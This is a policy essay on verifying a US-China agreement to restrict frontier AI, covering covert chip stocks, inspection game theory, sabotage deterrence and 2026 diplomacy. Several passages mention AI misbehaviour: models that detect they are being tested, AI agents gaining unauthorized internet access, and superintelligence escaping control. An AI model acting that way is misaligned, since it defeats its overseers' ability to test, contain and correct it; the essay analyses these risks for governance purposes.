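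People may reveal a hidden project sooner than its cooling towers would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by the draft treaty's first author, lists 28 ways to check that research limits are working, and rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as the best for detecting covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, with asylum for the informant's family. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so rival agencies could watch many of them and might notice if a group dropped out of sight.

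That advantage may not last. AI companies are trying to automate research, and Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of it by the time any agreement takes effect. With chips and a capable model, a secret project could then need very few people, which would leave fewer who might reveal it.

A tip is also useless unless someone investigates it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. No member has ever used this right. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches for covert AI research. This would make a search look less like an accusation by one government against another, but the United States and China would have to agree on the judge.

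### What a hidden 1.5 per cent could do

Suppose that Plan A's estimate is right and inspectors trace 98.5 per cent of the world's chips. The other 1.5 per cent of Epoch's 20.2 million is about 300,000. If each is as fast as an H100, the time they would take for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is:

10²⁷ ÷ (300,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

Training methods have become about three times more efficient each year. After another year at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 32 days.

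This calculation favors the cheat in several ways. It assumes that one project controls every missing chip and has connected them all. Three hundred thousand H100s would draw some 300 megawatts, far above the level at which a building can be detected by satellite. The project could spread them over thirty sites of 10,000 each, but the links between distant sites are much slower, which would lengthen the run. Developers also use chips for experiments and failed attempts, and need many more to run the finished model. On the other hand, the project could use the same chips for further training runs.

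A Plan A estimate of a covert Chinese project, quoted in readers' comments on the AI Futures Project post *Additional research for Plan A*, gives an 80 per cent probability that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently.

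The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This is more than 7 per cent of the chips that exist now, but the scenario is set some years ahead, when the world has many more. A cluster of that size could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 19 days. A reader who questioned the figure was told that it did not yet account for the chance of detection, but did not see how that fitted the supplement's wording about avoiding unambiguous evidence. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

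According to Astral Codex Ten, the project calculates that a state with the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That is the time for a small, secret effort to improve AI until it can defeat rivals who have the other 98.5 per cent and are also developing AI. The 96-day figure is much shorter because it covers only a single large training run. Plan A lets the legal stock of chips grow so that any hidden stock becomes a smaller share of the total.

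Scher and colleagues reject this measure because they think risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as on their share. The two plans differ here because they focus on different outcomes. The share matters most if the concern is that China might overpower the United States, since 300,000 hidden chips are much less use against 100 million than against one million. But someone might also use hidden chips to build a superintelligence that escapes control. For that purpose, 300,000 chips are equally dangerous however many others there are, unless AI on the legal chips could detect or contain the result. Plan A tries to prevent both outcomes, but its percentages are more reassuring about the first.

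The date of the agreement also matters. One reply in the same discussion says covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated programming. In the scenario, the deal comes a year before that, and the writer thinks an earlier start would be better still. As of October 2026, governments that want to follow this advice might have little time left.

### What a full count of the chips would miss

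Even if inspectors found every large cluster, they would miss much of the research that makes AI more capable. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100s, using around 10²¹ FLOP. Both figures are below the draft treaty's monitoring thresholds. A small team could therefore discover a better training method on hardware it was allowed to keep at home.

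Some discoveries would not be useful at once. Engineers report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and some of the most important advances bring their full benefit only at large scale. Someone who wanted to be sure that an idea worked at scale would need more chips and so would be easier to detect. Scher also suggests that inspectors review the code of every large declared run for methods not published before the agreement. A cheat could still invent such methods in secret but use them only on hidden chips.

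A legal ban would presumably discourage most researchers. In an informal guess that he calls speculative, Scher says frontier research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If it fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, the thousandfold gain in efficiency that now takes about six years would take about sixty, and the training limits would stay effective much longer. The estimate assumes that people do the research, but a single capable model running on hidden chips might replace many of those who had stopped.

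Inspectors could also miss stolen weights, because a theft leaves the victim's chips in place and the thief could run the model on a cluster too small for satellites to detect. Plan A would limit the flow of data out of its whitesites so tightly that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards would search visitors for storage devices. These measures would protect models at monitored sites once they took effect, but they could not recover anything stolen earlier.

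Inspectors would also struggle to judge the purpose of a computation that the rules allowed. C4ADS lists a facial recognition server that Minzu University of China ordered for smart classrooms, and finds the order especially worrying because the Chinese government has used such technology to watch ethnic minorities. The same equipment could serve either purpose. Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because inspectors would have to examine the equipment that armies most want to keep secret. Someone who asks an approved model for help with a programming problem may be working on a website or on the next generation of AI. Software that screens the questions might catch many attempts at AI development, but users can disguise what they are doing.

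Inspectors cannot learn what a model is trying to achieve by counting chips or FLOP. The United Nations brief includes compliance with safety evaluations among the things that states can verify, and an inspector can confirm that a company ran the required tests. But Scher notes that researchers lack tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, so a model's good results cannot establish its goals.

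### Opening the laboratories

Plan A would address several of these gaps by letting everyone see the research. If both governments could read all the code and follow all the experiments, they would not have to infer from power bills what a laboratory was doing. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at the testing organization METR, calls this "total research transparency", which roughly means that everyone can see what any AI researcher can see and run the same experiments. The model weights and customers' data would stay protected.

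The author had recently spent months gathering information from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about the risk that AI might escape control. METR had to justify each question in advance and could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and publicity staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss the material. A friend compared it to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the plans. The author argues that under full openness, outside scientists could find dangers they had not thought to ask about, and checking whether a company kept a rule would be almost trivial. Competitors would help, since they have the expertise to spot a violation and a motive to report it.

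The author admits this is a lot to ask. Companies would lose most of the value of their trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. A narrower system is more likely, in which third-party auditors see more than the public does, and the author's organization is trying to develop one. Companies would give up less, but outsiders would again have to rely on someone else to ask the right questions.

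Openness also gives every government the knowledge it would need to cheat. A covert project normally has to make its own discoveries or steal them. Under Plan A, it could freely read the world's best research and apply it on hidden chips without revealing the results. As compliant laboratories published more, the covert project would need less computing power.

Sharing research only between the two governments would not remove this danger. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant argued that the deal would then survive only if each government feared misaligned AI enough to refuse to run an extremely efficient method that the other could be running in secret. The participant thought this possible, but much harder than agreeing to the deal. Unlike full openness, keeping the research from the public might still stop smaller groups from copying it.

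Plan A tries to limit the damage by slowing the improvement of algorithms while letting the number of chips grow because, according to one of the replies about the covert project, algorithms spread to secret projects but compute doesn't. Another participant in the discussion of the announcement would do the opposite, severely restricting the supply of chips and accepting that algorithms will improve, and thinks this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. Research would then need less policing, and there would be fewer new chips to divert. But chips hidden before the agreement began would remain a larger share of the world's total, and every improvement in algorithms would make them more useful.

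## Formal models: when a rival gains by keeping the agreement

Inspectors need to catch cheating only often enough, and soon enough, that a government expects to do better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to calculate how often they must catch it.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose Washington and Beijing must each choose between racing to build superintelligence and holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, because racing wins the lead over a rival that holds back and avoids falling behind one that races. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. In an assurance game, each still prefers to race if the other races, but prefers to hold back if the other holds back.

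Belief in a shared danger can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The table below gives invented payoffs to one government for each combination of choices. In the last column, the government believes that a race by either side or both has a 25 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe worth −200 to everyone.

| This government | Its rival | If racing seems safe | If racing seems 25% likely to end in catastrophe |
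|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 40 | 40 |
| Races | Holds back | 100 | 25 |
| Holds back | Races | −60 | −95 |
| Races | Races | −20 | −65 |

If racing seems safe, a government does better to race against either kind of rival. If racing seems dangerous, it does best to match its rival's choice.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to superintelligence is a game of this second kind, which it calls a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side would change alone) is for both to race. A trust dilemma has a second equilibrium, in which both hold back. Fear of catastrophe does not guarantee that they will, because with the numbers in the last column, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspections are therefore useful even when neither side wants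 to cheat, because each needs assurance that the other will hold back.

If a government fears the race enough, even that doubt no longer affects its choice. If two states racing at once raised the danger to 50 per cent, joining the race would be worth −110, and a government would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

### How often inspectors must succeed

Now take a government that has signed an agreement, thinks superintelligence is safe, and is considering a secret dash for it. The agreement is worth 40 to it, a successful dash 100, and being caught in time −50. If *d* is the chance that the other side detects the dash in time, compliance pays when:

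40 ≥ 100(1 − *d*) − 50*d*

This holds if *d* is at least 0.4, so the other side could miss more than half of all dashes and still deter them. A discovery that comes after the cheat has already won counts as a miss. The required chance changes a great deal with the government's beliefs:

| What the government believes about a dash | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|
| Success is worth 100 | 40% |
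| Success is worth 300 | 74% |
| Success is worth 100, with a 20% risk of a catastrophe worth −200 | None |
| Success is worth 300, with the same risk | 64% |
| Success is worth 100, but being caught costs 200 instead of 50 | 20% |

In the third row, an undetected dash is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200, or 40, which is no more than the government gets by complying. A bigger prize makes a dash tempting again. The hardest signatory to deter is therefore one that expects superintelligence to be enormously powerful and is confident of controlling it. A heavier punishment also helps deter a dash, provided the government believes its rival would carry it out.

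False accusations make compliance less attractive. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest government 20 per cent of the time, and it suffered the same punishment as a cheat, keeping the agreement would be worth only 22 to it. Inspectors would then need at least a 52 per cent chance of catching a real dash to deter one.

This arithmetic describes one government making one decision. It leaves out what inspections reveal, how the values change over the years, and disagreements within the government. It also requires numbers that nobody has. American negotiators, for example, could only guess how much Beijing values superintelligence, and a bad guess could mislead them about how closely they need to monitor China's compliance.

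### How much fear is enough

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice between pausing and racing depends on the harm of losing control relative to the benefit of winning safely. In its model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. If both governments consider a catastrophe bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If their concern is low enough, both race. At intermediate levels of concern, they face an assurance game, in which each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.

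A fourth outcome is possible when one state is well ahead. The leader has enough of a lead to pause and does, but the laggard races to overtake it. That is awkward for an American-Chinese agreement in which inspectors mostly watch the United States because it owns most of the chips. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another formal study of risky technology races, has a more hopeful result for laggards. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

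The two states are most tempted to race when they are almost level. They are less tempted if the winner's advantage is smaller, which is an argument for sharing the benefits of AI. Governments also have less reason to race if they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues believe that fear of losing control is rising, making a pause more plausible. They cite expert statements, including a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. This shows that the idea has spread, but their model depends on the beliefs of the leaders who would decide. Many of the signatories were researchers, who have no power to order a pause. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

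### Knowing how close the rival is

Under an agreement with inspectors, each government learns how far ahead or behind it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In its model, each team has a given capability and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster.

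Suppose there are two teams, and that differences in capability can be up to twice as large as anything a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. The formulas in the paper then give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Losing is as bad as a disaster | Losing is half as bad as a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 19% |
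| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% |

A team has a strong reason to cut corners on safety if it knows its rival is close behind, but if it knows nothing about where the teams stand, it gains too little on average to justify the risk. Less hostility between the teams makes the race safer whatever they know.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck by adding a number for decisiveness, which measures how reliably a small lead turns into victory. By their formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and 98 per cent if it is 20. They find that, unless decisiveness is high, a race is safer when both states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Some states discover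 that they are too far apart for a race to be worthwhile, and the resulting gain in safety outweighs the danger from those that discover they are close.

The two papers agree more than they seem to, because the earlier one describes the extreme case in which the slightest lead is decisive. Superintelligence might be that case if self-improving AI could turn a lead of weeks into a permanent one. American and Chinese models are also fairly close, so full disclosure might give each side the bad news that the other is close. But both papers model races with no agreement to stop. Their warning about disclosure therefore applies mainly to the work that an agreement still allows, and to the period after an agreement breaks down, when each government would know exactly how close its rival was.

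### Inspections that reassure and expose

Inspectors may learn more than whether the host is cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. In its model, one state may arm and the other watches it. The watcher needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that it would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

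In the worked case, inspectors need a 40 per cent chance of detecting a dash in time. Suppose the access this requires would also let the inspecting government copy or sabotage its rival's AI, and doing so would be worth 60. The inspecting government would then break an agreement worth only 40 to it. Its rival can foresee this and will refuse the inspections. With less access, the agreement is too easy to cheat on, so there is no deal both states would keep, even if both would prefer one.

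Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction looked like evidence of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed how weak its forces were. The great powers did limit battleships, which their spies could count without inspections.

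In the model, if inspections reveal nothing except cheating, the two states can always reach a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would see its rival's violation at once and be no worse off than if there had never been a deal. An AI pause may be different, because a state that had sent its researchers home for two years would respond more slowly than one that had never stopped, so even instant detection might come too late.

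This conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares twenty-four military technologies on two scales. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might see. Long-range missiles are easy to inspect by both measures, while drones, cyber weapons and space weapons are hard to inspect by both and fall in the paper's "dead zone", where states reached almost no agreements.

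Vaynman and Volpe place military AI in the dead zone and conclude that efforts to control it will face insurmountable challenges. Like Klyman and Piliero, they would rather limit behaviour, and they accept that states could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding afterwards is reasonable for an influence campaign, but not for superintelligence if the damage might be permanent.

Their argument applies less strongly to a limit on the size of training runs, because inspectors would not have to judge what a model was for. Such a limit would put AI closer to combat aircraft, which are easy to recognize but sensitive to inspect. States have agreed to limit aircraft while restricting where and when inspectors could go, as in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. But as algorithms improved and dangerous runs needed fewer chips, AI would move back towards the dead zone.

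### Promises that outlive the balance of power

An agreement that suits two governments when they sign it may no longer suit one of them a few years later. No court can enforce an agreement against a great power, so each side has to judge whether its rival will still want to comply when circumstances change. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

If the leading state offers to pay the laggard to stay out of the race, it will have no reason to keep paying once the laggard can never catch up. The laggard expects this and refuses the offer. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a different bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The sharing keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. When the rewards of winning are high, this bargain works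 only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

The same problem arises during a pause even if neither side breaks a promise. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leader and a follower that both stop developing more capable AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. The follower starts six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up, because it has mostly been copying the leader's discoveries and the leader makes no new ones during the pause. As the follower gains chips, a secret project could close the same gap faster, and after two years of the pause it would need less than six months.

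As that time shrinks, so does the time the leader has to respond, and both states must spend more on monitoring to deter a breakout. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example this happens after about nineteen months:

| Condition | How long both states gain by cooperating |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
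| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. These figures suggest a weakness in letting chips accumulate during a pause, but they do not show that the plan would fail. They rest on assumed payoffs and on the AI Futures Project's own guesses about the speed of progress, and several improvements together might extend the time further. The model counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. If inspections also exposed secrets, as Coe and Vaynman expect, the agreement would stop being worthwhile sooner.

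By the same logic, limiting chip production would slow a breakout. Faster detection would also help. Aarne and Petrie point out that if each state could verify the other's compliance almost in real time, a state that suddenly broke the agreement would gain only if it could complete some decisive action within hours. They warn that if leaders came to believe an AI could do this, agreements that rely only on verification would become unstable and dangerous.

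### Enforcement by sabotage

Detecting a violation deters states only if it has consequences. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect treaties to fail without the threat of force, and would rely on sabotage. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), of which Plan A's kill switch is one version, rivals would act in stages against any AI project meant to win dominance. They could begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its data or model, and then openly launch cyberattacks on its cooling or power supply. At a late stage, they could fire missiles at the data centre.

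Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists and needs no lengthy negotiation, because AI projects are hard to protect. Building a data centre underground can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and would push a project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Insiders or hackers could still compromise it. In the worked case, a credible threat of this kind would push the payoff from being caught far below −50. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that mutual deterrence, unlike a race, slows both sides.

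Secret sabotage may not deter a government that does not know it has been punished. Training runs often fail without sabotage, which makes sabotage harder to detect and retaliation less likely. But a government that blames a software fault may just start the run again.

The main objection is that rivals would not know when to act. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), chips and data centres are poor signs of progress because a better algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025. Spies might also fail to report a breakthrough in time if it came quickly or happened in one of many scattered laboratories. Spying can itself raise tensions, because agents monitoring a rival's progress may also steal what their own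 state needs to overtake it.

A government that failed to detect a rival's breakthrough might lose everything, while one that mistook a national cloud service's stockpile of chips for a military project might start a needless war. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that a rival is making a dash for a breakthrough in one month out of a hundred, and that a warning sign appears in 90 per cent of those months but also in 5 per cent of the others. About 85 per cent of the warnings would then be false. Yet a government that waited for better evidence would risk acting too late. A rival that knew this might expect an attack and strike first.

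Hendrycks and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they need not depend on spies, and they suggest that AI systems could examine a data centre and report only whether it was building a dangerous new model. They also mention a joint off-switch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise notes that states could increase both visibility and the ability to sabotage to make deterrence stable. AI Frontiers accepts that deterrence could work once its gaps are filled, but objects to relying on inspection tools that did not yet exist. By 2026, engineers had built only parts of these tools, on a small scale.

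If inspection is the answer to the objection, sabotage can only punish violations of a verified agreement, not replace the agreement. That punishment may also become cruder over time. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI-driven surveillance could make laboratories much harder to infiltrate. If laboratories also became resistant to cyberattack, only missiles would be left, and a government would have to choose between doing nothing and an act of war. A shared lock would allow a milder response to an ambiguous warning, but it would work only on declared chips.

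### Companies, legislatures and new leaders

The models treat each state as a single player with steady preferences. Friedman's critique of Plan A largely concerns what happens without that assumption. In the United States, private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts decide what the government may do with private property. State governments influence energy and construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. A president who had just won an election on a promise to control AI would still face all of these constraints.

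Companies have different payoffs from their governments. The benefits of an agreement, such as a lower risk of war or catastrophe, go to everyone, while a company that secretly trains a better model keeps most of the profit. If the worst it expects is a fine, it may cheat even when its government wants to comply. The rival government would then have to decide whether the company had acted alone or with its government's approval, and would have reason to suspect approval.

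Friedman rejects the assumption that Chinese leaders would agree to Plan A once they understood the danger. Even then, the Communist Party might prefer weaker AI that it controls to stronger AI that foreigners inspect.

The two countries also have to agree on who gets what. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits the strategist Thomas Schelling with the idea that rivals share an interest in cooperating while each wants the best possible terms. Friedman makes a similar point about Plan A. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but Washington would find these hardest to give. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. If an agreement were worth 60 to one side and −10 to the other, better inspections would not persuade the second government to sign. It would need something in return,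 and Friedman suggests relaxing export controls on certain conditions.

Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role, arguing that it obstructs arms control only because each side refuses inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. Safer inspections would then solve the problem. This is plausible for legislators who mainly fear cheating, but safer inspections would not address the objections of investors who would lose money if everyone complied, or of a party that sees foreign inspectors as a threat to its rule.

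A change of leader can undo an agreement that both countries have ratified and kept. If a new president thought the deal was worth 10 instead of 40, the chance of detection needed to deter a dash would rise from 40 to 60 per cent, even if the chips and inspectors stayed the same. The president could also openly withdraw from the agreement. According to Friedman, Plan A's own analysis gives a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

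Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, backed by domestic laws that could survive a change of leadership. A new government would have less reason to abandon such a modest agreement, and its rival would lose less if the agreement were abandoned.

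## Observation: what the United States and China agreed to in 2026

The first limit on AI that the United States and China agreed on was the Biden-Xi statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. The obligation was extremely narrow, yet it took more than a year to negotiate. As far as anyone knows, it did not require either military to change its plans, and it gave neither government a way to verify the other's compliance.

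The pace of diplomacy picked up under President Trump, but the two governments put little in writing. American officials have described more than the official texts contain, and experts in both countries have proposed still more, so the source of each claim matters.

### What the governments wrote down

Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. CISS, a university centre, has long held unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution. Beijing soon confirmed the plan. Both governments worried that terrorists and criminal gangs might misuse AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Quartz (2026) noted in July that it would be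 the first official dialogue on AI between the two countries under Trump.

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. China Daily's report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has only one sentence about AI in its text, despite the headline.

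Xi then went to Washington for three days. At the end of the visit, the two governments published statements committing them to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue their dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another session by November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which could help in an emergency whether or not AI had caused it. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

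The White House wants the channel to help calm serious incidents. Its announcement gave no opening date, and it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). No published rule would therefore stop either government from ignoring a warning or keeping quiet about an accident of its own.

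The two governments gave different accounts of what to call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but went on calling the technology artificial intelligence. The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty banning superintelligence, because the two governments would have to agree on what the word covered.

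### An understanding without a text

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific Rim countries. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But the American broadcaster VOA reported that neither government included this in a written statement after the talks.

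Bessent's sentence contains two different rules, one covering any military decision and the other covering only major actions. A ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first but perhaps not the second. Bessent did not explain which rule the presidents had accepted.

The Chinese account is more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff (2026). The foreign ministry's summary of the meeting used similar language but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. The Chinese account is compatible with what Bessent described but does not confirm it. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) in the Epoch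 Times, but did not define them.

If Bessent's account is right, the understanding covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but is much vaguer. The Czech article raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. Under the looser reading, one officer could sign an order in the morning and leave a swarm of drones to choose its targets all day. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. Compliance would be hard to check in any case, because satellite images can show the damage from a strike but not whether a person approved it.

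Both armed forces also have reasons to keep the human role small. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. Commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless someone has clearly defined which decisions people must make. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on human responsibility for military AI, but neither had passed.

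### The session planned for November

The next round of the dialogue should have begun to fill in these details. It was scheduled for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article published beforehand by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Three days before that date, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the meeting as due that month. It is unclear whether the two sides met on the 27th and, if they did, whether they agreed on anything.

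The preparations went through the same trade talks as the first session. Officials who also negotiate tariffs can offer concessions in one area in return for progress in another, which may help. But a dispute over soybeans could also delay talks about runaway AI. Neither delegation leader is a defence or intelligence official.

The Chinese side seems to have wanted to discuss specifics. Someone close to the Chinese negotiators said concrete questions were left until November because there was too little time in September, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The post proposes three subjects for discussion. The two countries could define which risks are major and which model behaviours amount to a severe loss of control. They could agree on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what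 information, and what happens if it fails to. They could also bring AI into a wider framework in which more countries have a voice.

Penalties for failing to report an incident would go well beyond a hotline. Someone would have to establish that the incident happened and that the other government knew about it, and the two states have no agreed way to do that.

Bessent's list was different but overlapped. After the New York talks, he wanted the two countries to reach a common view of the main dangers, which he said were runaway AI agents and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).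 The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, also thinks the talks should turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Exchanging testing methods would not limit what either government could release, but if both used similar tests, each would at least know what the other meant by a dangerous result.

Outside experts have focused on which incidents should prompt one government to call the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The channel could be used often under Triolo's threshold but might go unused for years under Chan's. Chan's colleague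 Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident involving nuclear command systems.

### Where these steps stand on the ladder

Everything the two governments have done so far belongs near the bottom of the ladder of cooperation:

| Step | Basis | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Statement by both leaders | Second rung: a limit that each keeps at home |
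| Incident channel, September 2026 | Written statements by both governments, without published rules | First rung: notification |
| Continuing dialogue, September 2026 | Written statements by both governments | Below the first rung |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's expectation | Below the first rung |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's account, with a more general Chinese one | Second rung, if his account is right |
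| Inspection, mutual consent or joint ownership | No agreement | Third to fifth rungs |

The two limits concern what an army may let AI decide. The proposals for a shared lock concern what a company or laboratory may build, which neither limit restricts. A government could take part in every step in the table and still train any model it wanted. Nothing the two governments have published gives either of them a right to know that the other is about to start a large training run, let alone the power to prevent it.

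### Why neither side has gone further

The American reason is the country's lead over China. As Xi left Washington in September, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half. He said he was "not looking to open it up" and that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". His estimate is two or three times the six months that Scher and colleagues allow. If he believes it, he would see a deal to restrain both countries as mainly benefiting China.

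Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead". He called Chinese models dangerous, blamed them for cyberattacks, and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The best Nvidia chip that China could buy was the second-tier H200, which required a licence.

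For Washington, these export controls partly take the place of an agreement. They slow China without its consent and do not limit what the United States itself can do. An American president would want a lot in return for replacing them with a lock that applied to both countries.

Many in China see the same facts from the position of the weaker country. Chinese critics have complained that AI "arms control" could freeze the present inequality between the two countries, much as the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South. The commentators expected more American restrictions, which they thought would push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

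That may be partly true. Bessent himself has noted that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, though he thinks that industry is probably many years behind. If China succeeds, Washington will lose some of its power to slow its rival, and a joint lock on chips will be harder to build because the two countries will no longer depend on the same few factories.

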